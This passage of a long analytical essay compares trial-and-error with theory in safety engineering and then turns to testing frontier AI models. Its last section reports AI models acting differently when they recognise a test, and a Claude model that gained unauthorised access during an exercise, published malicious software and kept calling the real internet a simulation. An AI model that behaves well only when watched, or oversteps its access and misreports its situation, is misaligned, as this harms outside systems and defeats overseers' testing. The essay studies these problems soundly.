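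His essay is mainly advice on where researchers should focus, and it does not establish how likely any of these failures is. The advice also assumes that the cases where iteration can work will mostly be resolved without special effort. But someone still has to do the iterating, and a company in a hurry may do it badly.

### An 11 per cent chance

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms (2025) takes the dangers Wentworth describes seriously but doubts that they make success impossible. He asks whether careful researchers could start with an AI system that is roughly *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down, and improve it step by step until it was fully corrigible.

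His imaginary system, Yunna, is like a team of a thousand brilliant people who think very fast. It reasons in words that its makers can read. They also set traps to catch misbehaviour, and specialists examine its internal workings. In training, the makers rewarded it for accepting shutdown and for reporting copies of itself that propose scheming. But the training examples contain mistakes, so it has learned a flawed version of corrigibility that might fail in unfamiliar conditions.

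Harms thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would be reckless and would probably fail. He and Wentworth disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it would fail. Harms reduces Wentworth's dangers to three and guesses how likely each is to cause disaster: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception or hidden problems, and 70 per cent for confusion about what corrigibility really is. The chance of avoiding all three is then

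$$0.75\times0.5\times0.3\approx0.11.$$

He describes this as thinking out loud. The multiplication treats the dangers as independent, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If a team good enough to avoid the most likely danger would also avoid the other two, the chance of success would be 30 per cent. If the steps that avoid one danger tend to cause another, the chance could be as low as zero.

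Harms sees some reasons for hope. He expects vigilant staff to have a reasonable chance of noticing if a system suddenly becomes more capable, and he expects a partly corrigible system to search its own reasoning for schemes and problems. He also thinks philosophers might work out what corrigibility requires, because it is a simpler target than human values in general. They could use the AI's suggestions, paraphrased by other programs to make it harder for the AI to manipulate its readers.

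Wentworth objected in the comments that training acts only on a system's outputs, so it can select for reports that sound like the results of an honest search, but not for the search itself. Writing a convincing report may well be easier than searching. People, too, often settle on an answer and then make up a story about how they reached it.

Harms compared this with doubting that a pupil who solves equations understands algebra. The teacher can set harder problems, leave the room or ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth replied that people who use an easy measurement to learn about something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks the direction of their conclusion is as likely to be wrong as right, and that they would do better to ignore the measurement.

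De Havilland's engineers made roughly this mistake when they trusted the Comet's test cabin. But Froude's ship models predicted the drag on a real ship, and he could check the relation between model and ship on Greyhound. Harms's researchers would need to check Yunna's reports about itself in a similar way, using a case where they already knew what the system was trying to do. They could create such a case by training a known fault into a weak model, as Kaplan proposed. They would still have to assume that a stronger model's reports were equally reliable.

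### Only one attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will not get a second attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Researchers have to develop their safety methods before any AI system is able to kill everyone, while they can still survive their mistakes. But the methods also have to work afterwards, on a superintelligence that differs from every system the researchers have tested, if only because it really could take control. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be left to improve them.

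Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) supports this with the history of space probes. NASA could not send a technician to Mars to repair Viking 1, so engineers built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, controllers sent an update to protect the ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

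NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, 11 months after launch and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky stresses that NASA had experience with earlier probes, well-understood physics and years of careful planning. He thinks these advantages brought the mission close to success but were not enough.

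These examples show that a means of repair can itself fail, and that competent people can miss a fatal problem in something new. They do not show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose probes that NASA lost. Viking 1 had landed successfully and worked for six years before the bad update, so it is also an example of a hard first attempt that went well. After losing Mars Observer, NASA launched Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 with copies of most of the lost instruments, and that mission succeeded. Yudkowsky accepts that the loss of Mars Observer was final only for the project, but his argument about AI depends on the further claim that a bad enough failure would be final for everyone.

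Some critics answer that companies release one AI model after another and so get many attempts. Yudkowsky compares this to saying that France had many chances in 1940 because its soldiers fought many battles. France could survive losing some of those battles, but once Germany got round the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, the French had no time to build a better one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurred two claims. The first is that people must make AI safe on the *first critical try*, meaning the first time failure would be irreversible. The second is that they can learn nothing about how to do this from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepted the first claim but expected ordinary trial and error to teach researchers a great deal beforehand. Yudkowsky denies ever saying that they would learn nothing.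 He argues that what matters is whether they can learn enough, since NASA learned from its earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer.

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the problem that Soares illustrated with his mock dictator "generalization without room for mistakes". Carlsmith points out that such generalization need not be hard in itself. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one, and NASA landed people on the moon at the first attempt.

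NASA tested as much of the moon landing as it could in advance. Two months before the landing, Apollo 10's crew flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. A comparable test for an AI system, one that takes it most of the way to a real chance of seizing control, is much harder to define.

Carlsmith lists several reasons the step is harder with AI. Researchers may be unable to tell whether a complicated action was good, or may recognise bad behaviour without knowing how to train it away. They cannot yet create some of the situations they would like to test, such as one in which somebody really has cured cancer. The system may be working against them, and they understand little about its internals. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems become more capable, because a system good enough at hacking or persuasion may have a dangerous opportunity in almost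 any test.

On the other hand, researchers can test an AI system in ways that NASA could not test a probe. They can run it on a vast number of safe inputs, find the ones that lead to bad behaviour, and vary the details to see which matter. They can repeat this after each change in training. Carlsmith adds that if a system behaves well the first time it has a dangerous opportunity, this is evidence that the method works, and the system may be able to help make its successors safe.

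### Starship and missile defence

SpaceX has been able to keep testing and revising Starship, its giant reusable rocket, because the test rockets carry no crew and the company can afford to lose them. Each of the first 14 upper stages ended up in the ocean, some as planned and some in burning pieces, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. The company has put at least $15 billion of its own money into the project.

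The fourteenth flight, on 28 September 2026, was the first to reach orbit. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that SpaceX cut that flight short because an engine shut down too early during the climb. The fifteenth took off on 13 November. The ship circled the Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it. PBS News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026) describes this as the first capture of a Starship returning from space.

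SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster, the rocket's first stage, on the same flight. The company's preliminary findings, reported in The Insider's *SpaceX впервые вернула Starship с орбиты на стартовую башню* (2026), are that the booster's engines stopped early after a signal that propellant was low. The guidance system calculated that the booster could no longer reach the tower and steered it towards the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded. Within a day the company had a probable sequence of events and could start looking for the signal's cause. It had caught boosters on three earlier flights and reflown one of them.

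A failed test flight can endanger people even with no crew aboard. In January 2025 a SpaceX Starship broke up over the Turks and Caicos Islands, and airliners had to change course to avoid the debris. SpaceX can continue testing this way only if it keeps people out of the path of the debris.

A single catch is also weak evidence of how reliable the next one will be. One success rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a failure probability above 95 per cent, by the reasoning behind the $3/p$ rule. NASA plans to land astronauts on the moon in 2028, and SpaceX still has to show that the lunar version of Starship it is developing for such landings can refuel in orbit. But SpaceX can rehearse much of a crewed mission without a crew, and the rocket's engines will not behave differently because people are on board.

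The Strategic Defense Initiative could not be rehearsed in this way. In 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The defence software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a government panel on the problem and resigned in June 1985.

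In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argues that nobody could test missile-defence software under realistic conditions before a war, and that the war would be over too soon for anyone to repair it. Military software normally becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The US Navy sent programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers' trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. The designers of a missile defence would also have to guess what its targets would look like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack.

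Parnas argued that partial tests would not be enough, because a program has an enormous number of separate states and a tiny change in its input can lead to completely different behaviour. In a structure or an analogue circuit working within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer can be fairly confident about the cases between two tests. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever justifiably trust the system.

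The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, published its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), that December. The panel agreed that nobody could test a missile defence at full scale without a war, and that its software would contain errors. It rejected the contractors' designs it had examined because they required excessively complex software and nobody could test them adequately. But it concluded that suitable software would be feasible within several years if designers planned the whole system around the need to test it.

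The panel's model was the nuclear missile force, which nobody could test at full scale either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. The parts of a defence do not fail independently in this way if they all depend on a central computer. The panel therefore recommended groups of weapons that could work largely by themselves, so that tests on a few would predict the performance of all of them. It estimated that some kinds of close coordination, such as preventing two weapons from firing at the same target, would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, so designers could often do without close coordination.

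This answer is clever because it treats the value of a small test as something designers can improve, but it depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose a defence has 1,000 weapons, each of which destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, they will nearly always destroy between 760 and 840 targets. Now suppose that in one war out of 20, a fault in their shared software disables them all. The average falls only from 800 to 760, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they destroy nothing, and peacetime tests on single weapons might never reveal the fault. An unfamiliar decoy could have the same effect, because every weapon would meet it on the same day.

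Parnas and the panel also judged the system by different standards. He took Reagan's goal literally and asked whether anyone could be highly confident that the software would work when needed. The panel thought even an imperfect early defence would be useful, because Soviet planners could not be sure how many warheads would get through. A test that is good enough to show that a system meets the panel's goal may fall far short of showing that it meets Reagan's.

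The argument continued for years. In *Star Wars Software*, panel members Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz complained that Parnas and another critic, Herbert Lin, were responding to their own concerns rather than to the report. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability that software problems would make the defence fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* disputes that finding. The United States never built the full system, so the question remained open.

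### How much an early trial can show

AI developers can repeat their trials even more easily than SpaceX can. But like the designers of a missile defence, they may face an opponent that adapts, because an AI system might behave well only while it recognises that it is being tested or has no chance of achieving its aims. The debate about iteration in AI is mostly about how much this limits what early trials can show.

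An invented example puts the disagreement into numbers. Suppose researchers think a new training method has an even chance of being sound. A sound method passes every trial on weaker systems. Among unsound methods, a share $s$ have faults that appear only once a system can really take control, and enough trials on weaker systems will expose all the others. After a long series of trials without a failure, the probability that the method is sound is

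$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,s}=\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

This is about 95 per cent if $s$ is 5 per cent, but about 53 per cent if $s$ is 90 per cent. The second figure is hardly higher than before the trials, and further trials on weaker systems will not raise it.

Christiano's position implies that $s$ is fairly small, which would be true if, for instance, systems usually tried to deceive people before they were good at it. Yudkowsky's position implies that $s$ is close to 1, and he also thinks that a new method is very unlikely to be sound. If only one method in 20 is sound, a long run of successful trials raises the probability that a method is sound to about 51 per cent when $s$ is 5 per cent, but to less than 6 per cent when $s$ is 90 per cent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky about new methods could therefore still learn a lot from trials if most faults showed up early.

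The value of $s$ also depends on what researchers do after a failed trial. If they find and remove the cause, they may make an unsound method sound. But if they only keep training until the system passes, the fault may remain in a form that trials can't detect, which is Wentworth's worry about human feedback.

Nobody has measured $s$, and measuring it directly would require a system that is able to take control. One researcher who commented on Yudkowsky's post called the disagreement quantitative. He expected work with weaker systems to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially, depending on how long people have, how well they use the time and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. He said the post had given him no reason to change that estimate. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky's view that a single important difference between the systems could make the first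 critical try fail.

The space probes cannot settle this, because they are evidence about how well ground tests predict the behaviour of machinery in space. Successive generations of AI models would be better evidence. Researchers could use an older model to predict which faults a more capable one will have, write the predictions down, and check them when the new model is ready. Repeated serious faults that nobody had predicted would be a reason to think $s$ is large. A long run of correct predictions would give some reason to trust the next one, but all of them would be about models that could not yet take control.

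## When theory was wrong, and when it had to replace the test

When the failure that matters is too dangerous to test, people have to rely on theory. Nuclear physicists in the 1940s and 1950s had about as good a theory as engineers ever get. Using it, they were badly wrong about one bomb, but they seem to have been right about a question on which everyone's life depended.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear device called Bravo, the first shot of its Castle series, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15, the largest yield of any American nuclear explosion.

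Much of the energy of such a device comes from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuses especially easily. Bravo's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers counted on neutrons to produce tritium from lithium-6, and they treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. But neutrons also turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium, as The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains, so the device had much more usable fuel than they had allowed for. Their assumption was good for slow neutrons, which have little effect on lithium-7, but many of the neutrons in the explosion were fast enough to break it up. For the same reason, Romeo, a later shot in the series, also gave about three times the yield first predicted for it.

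*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes three ways a scientific prediction can fail. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to a particular case may leave something out, or the calculation may be wrong. They class Bravo as a failure of the model, because the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction. A laboratory could have corrected the model by firing fast neutrons at lithium-7. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate, based on the rate at which the Earth loses heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so Kelvin left out the heat it produces, and nobody could have told him what to measure to correct his estimate.

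Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024), the authorities evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 American servicemen, and Rongelap Atoll became uninhabitable. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of its crew died. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) estimate in *Castle Bravo* that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation doses.

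Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, disagree with the common view that the lithium was to blame for all this. They point out that the designers had also calculated an upper limit of about 15 megatons and, though they did not expect to reach it, thought safety planners should allow for it. The task force's policy was to protect people against the largest possible yield and equipment against the most probable one. William Ogle, who commanded its scientists, had planned for a yield even larger than 15 megatons, which may have saved lives.

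The size of a bomb's mushroom cloud also grows more slowly than its yield. Union, a 7-megaton shot later in the series, produced a cloud 94,000 feet high that spread 45 miles across in ten minutes, not much smaller than Bravo's. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have reached the atolls even if Bravo had performed as designed. They accept that the extra yield made matters worse, but comparing the clouds does not show how much smaller the islanders' doses would have been without it.

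The fallout estimates also had weaknesses. Before the shot, scientists scaled up measurements from a 1951 surface explosion in Nevada that yielded about 1.2 kilotons. Even at Bravo's expected yield, they were extrapolating by a factor of 5,000.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse its nuclei, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the idea to colleagues, including Hans Bethe, who later headed the bomb project's theoretical division. They concluded that it could not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first explosion.

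They compared two rates. Hot air would gain energy as nitrogen nuclei fused. It would lose energy because its electrons would give off radiation, most of which would escape. The ratio of the two is a safety factor that depends on the temperature $T$:

$$S(T)=\frac{\text{rate of energy loss at }T}{\text{rate of energy gain at }T}.$$

If $S$ is greater than 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it, and the burning dies out.

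Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst case: that nuclei react almost every time they collide, that each reaction releases as much energy as any likely reaction could, and that all this energy stays where it is released. Even then, they found that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the reactions would replace at most 63 per cent of the energy lost.

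A second margin was much larger than the factor of 1.6, which alone seems small for a risk to the whole world. The reaction could sustain itself only if a bomb heated a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because too much of the energy would escape from a smaller one. The physicists estimated that heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take all the energy from the complete fission of 1.5 million kilograms of bomb material. About one kilogram underwent fission in each of the first bombs.

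Physicists could not have used a test explosion to find out in advance whether a bomb would ignite the air. If the air had ignited, nobody would have survived to use the result. If a small bomb had done no harm, they would still have needed theory to predict whether a larger one would be safe, so they had to decide by calculation or give up the bomb.

They could, however, test parts of the calculation. Laboratories had fired neutrons at nitrogen and found that a nucleus reacted as if it were a target with an area of at most about an eighth of a barn, the unit used for such areas. The calculation assumed two barns for collisions between two nitrogen nuclei. The neutron measurement suggested that this assumption was generous, although it did not give the figure for two nitrogen nuclei. The physicists wrote that the complexity of their argument and its weak experimental basis made further work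 highly desirable.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing because it rests on well-established principles. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project, reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure.

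In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated what it would take to make a planet burn in this way. They found that if the Earth's oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium, another heavy form of hydrogen, a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite them. The largest bomb ever exploded yielded about 50 megatons. This result is more informative than saying only that ignition is impossible, because it shows how far real conditions are from those in which the oceans could ignite.

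The Bravo designers had a harder task in one respect, because they had to predict a particular number. To rule out ignition, physicists only had to show that one rate was larger than another, and they could overestimate the danger wherever they were unsure. Treating lithium-7 as inert underestimated the danger, because any reaction it underwent could only make the explosion larger.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

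Even a cautious calculation may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety argument supplies only the risk of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Call that risk $r$. If there is a chance $f$ that the argument is flawed, and a chance $c$ of catastrophe when it is, the total risk is

$$R=(1-f)\,r+f\,c.$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is also one in 1,000, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the reported one.

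Before a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, began work in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it.

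This is a very long failure-free record, but cosmic-ray collisions don't fully represent those in a collider. Debris from a cosmic-ray collision flies off at high speed, while head-on collisions in a collider can leave debris moving slowly enough to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 analysis allowed for this difference and put the risk below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk it calculated.

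The safety argument had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could live on a planet that had been destroyed. People would see a long safe record whether such disasters were common or rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument and obtained an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was probably right despite the flaw.

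Adding steps to an argument gives it more places to go wrong, but independent arguments can protect against each other's mistakes. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva might create black holes, physicists argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it should carry an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that became trapped in the Earth without harm. If that argument failed too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think the combination is much stronger than any of its parts, though they did not think it should settle the question.

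### What a proof covers

For software, a theory can be a mathematical proof. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and prove that the program meets it. A second program, the verifier, checks each step of the proof. The proof covers every input within the specification, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

But the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The specification has to describe what people want. The operating system, network and computer have to behave as the programmers assumed, and the verifier has to work.

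In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked how well such assumptions held in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is supposed to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, writing tests, and using a tool that disturbed the network and files, for example by repeating messages.

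| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | After part of the verifier crashed, the tools approved any program at all |
| Specifications and checks | 2 | A program could pass even if it carried out the same request twice |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, in more than eight months of looking. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. A sample of one year's bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the systems without proofs are larger, do more and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they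 covered.

Chapar's proof was valid but did not protect the working system, because it assumed a reliable network. Chapar's computers exchanged messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, and a repeated message could replace a new value with an old one. As with Ariane 5, the calculation was right for the conditions it assumed, but nobody had made sure that the real conditions matched.

IronFleet shows how a specification can require too little. The researchers switched off its protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew the specification did not cover this and did not consider it a bug. But an engineer who had heard only that IronFleet was "proved correct" could easily have assumed that the proof covered this protection.

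The researchers then built a set of tests aimed at the boundaries between proved and unproved parts, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The code at these boundaries is usually only a few hundred lines long, so the proofs had made testing much easier by showing where it was most needed. Bougé had shown that conclusive software tests depend on a proof. Here proofs also depend on tests, because people have to test a proof's assumptions before they can rely on it.

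More recently, Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* also reports faults in programs based on Raft, a protocol that has a formal specification. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding that specifications are not enough, but it also says that programmers would have made vastly more mistakes without one. These programs are weaker evidence about proofs than the three research systems, because a specification of the design is not a proof about the code. Building provably safe AI poses a harder version of the same problem, because the specification would have to define "safe".

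### Nuclear weapons without full tests

During the Castle series, the task force sometimes used the result of one test instead of running another. When a device from Livermore performed badly, scientists could tell that a second device would not work as intended either, so they cancelled its test. In September 1992, after more than a thousand nuclear tests, the United States began a moratorium on them. For the next three decades, its laboratories had to assess the whole stockpile without nuclear explosions.

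Nuclear warheads raise the same problem of evidence as the burst cabin, though here the failure would be a warhead that didn't explode. The warheads were growing older than their designers had planned for, and nobody could explode one as a test. Under the stockpile stewardship programme, technicians take apart a sample of warheads and look for corrosion, cracks and other signs of age. Scientists set off the conventional explosives around substitute materials and take X-ray pictures of what happens. They also run experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use giant lasers to briefly produce extreme temperatures and pressures.

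Computer simulations connect these results. Scientists check the programs against records of the old explosions, and they can no longer add to those records. Some quantities in the programs also come from fitting the records, so the simulations are partly a theory and partly a table of results like Durand and Lesley's. They are most reliable for designs close to ones already tested, because an error in the physics may then affect the old warhead and the refurbished one in nearly the same way, and so mostly cancel when scientists compare the two. That reason doesn't apply to a new design.

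The laboratories express their confidence by comparing a margin $M$ with an uncertainty $U$. The margin is the gap between how well some part of the warhead should perform and the minimum it needs. Suppose the minimum is 100 units, the expected performance is 130, and the uncertainty is 15. Then

$$\frac{M}{U}=\frac{130-100}{15}=2.$$

An untried design with the same expected performance but an uncertainty of 40 has a ratio of 0.75, so the part might well fall short. A simulation could give 130 for both designs, but the uncertainty is larger for the untried one because the old tests provide less evidence about it.

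This is why the programme has tried to keep refurbished warheads close to the originals. But the effects of replacement parts and ageing can slowly add up, as small changes did in bridges. In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found no evidence that the changes so far had made the warheads harder to certify. That is somewhat reassuring, but JASON relied on the same methods that its finding supports, and only an explosion could check the finding directly.

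### When a theory is incomplete

Those who put theory first can reply that these failures show only that the theories were incomplete. The Bravo designers had left out a reaction, Chapar's programmers had misunderstood the network, and the designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did not know that wind could make a light deck twist. In each case, a more complete theory would have predicted the failure.

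This is true, but the same reply could excuse any failure. If people call a theory complete only after its predictions have succeeded, no failed prediction can count against relying on theory. The reply also doesn't help anyone who has to decide before the test. On the day before the Bravo test, nobody could have used the prediction's failure to tell that the model was incomplete.

Empiricists have a similar excuse, because after any accident they can say that the tests did not go far enough. Either side can make its claim refutable by stating beforehand which conditions it covers. If engineers do this for a theory, a failure within those conditions is evidence against the theory, while a failure outside them is evidence against the decision to use it there. The proofs of the three software systems met this standard fairly well, because researchers could check many of the assumptions against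 the real network and identify the false ones.

Writing down assumptions also lets people test them one at a time. The assumption that lithium-7 hardly reacts could be tested on a small sample in a laboratory instead of in a bomb. Chapar's programmers could have tested theirs by repeating a message on purpose, without waiting for a failure in real use. A theory can thus replace an impossible test with several feasible ones, as Irwin's criterion does for the cold pressure vessel.

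But people can list only the assumptions they know they are making. Kelvin could not have written "assuming no radioactivity". This is a reason to prefer theories whose conclusions hold despite large errors, and to ask how much worse things could be than the best estimate. The physicists who studied the atmosphere did both. At Bravo, Ogle did not know that the estimate was wrong about lithium-7, but he kept his own people far enough away to allow for a larger explosion than anyone predicted. The islanders had no comparable protection from fallout, which, according to Kunkle and Ristvet, would have reached them even if the prediction had been right.

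## Testing frontier AI models

Developers of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have to decide whether to release a model when nobody can list all its uses. People use a single model to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs for hours at a time. Froude, by contrast, knew that a hull would move through water and which speeds and sizes mattered. AI developers also have no equivalent of Froude's law to predict how a model will behave in a task nobody has tried, so they base the decision mostly on tests.

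OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages with a safety review between them. During training, the company keeps the model in *sandboxes*, computers cut off from other systems. Its staff then use the model for practical work, and finally the company releases it more widely. Isolation and monitoring matter most at first, because the developer can't yet count on the model to behave well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that leading developers plan tests during training, before release and after it. Their policies also set conditions for halting.

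The developer draws a different inference from each kind of trial.

| What the developer does | What it infers | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the model hard tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer | A model that fails could not do such things in use | Somebody with better tools or more time gets more out of the model |
| Stages a request for help with a crime, or a chance for the model to misbehave | The model would act the same way in real use | The model recognises the test, or the scenario lacks whatever triggers the behaviour |
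| Stages misbehaviour to check the monitoring programs | The monitors would catch real misbehaviour | Real misbehaviour looks different |
| Gives the model to staff or a few customers first | Later users will resemble early ones | Later users try things that early ones did not |

All four inferences are test-selection hypotheses. Some conclusions from tests need much less support. If a model breaks into the practice computer, it has the ability to do so, just as a pressure vessel that bursts in a proof test is unfit for delivery.

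### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports a study of it by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers trained models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly sabotaging a task. In staged tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But in one experimental run, evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. By altering remarks about testing in the models' written reasoning, the researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common.

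A simple calculation shows how much this could distort a result. Suppose a model recognises a share $w$ of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves at a rate $b$ when it notices nothing. The tests then measure

$$(1-w)\,b.$$

If $w$ is 20.6 per cent, a measured rate of 0.4 per cent means a true rate of only about 0.5 per cent. Test recognition could explain the whole fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent only if the model recognised 97 per cent of the tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. It may also recognise mostly the tests in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, and the formula would then underestimate the distortion.

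A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercise and left the model connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

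Anthropic at first took these statements to show what the model believed. Its researchers later reran the model from points in the record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue its task.

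The researchers then built simulated versions of the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. When the newer models did harm in a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, they always first stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated. The test may therefore exaggerate the danger if these models would stop on the real internet, but it may be accurate if they would call the real internet a simulation too, as Mythos 5 did.

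Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a test that had no permitted solution and contained signs of both simulation and reality. It has since added one, but says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in use is still an open research problem.

### When the tests run out

METR measures a model's abilities by its *time horizon*. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

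$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k},$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls. At $t=h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon.

METR's suite contained 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 of which took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the upper end of the suite. Estimates of that length then depend on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve, so METR can tell that the model is very capable but can't reliably measure its limit.

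Even below the limit, a horizon is weak evidence of high reliability. If $h$ is 16 hours and $k$ is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task, but a 99 per cent chance only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

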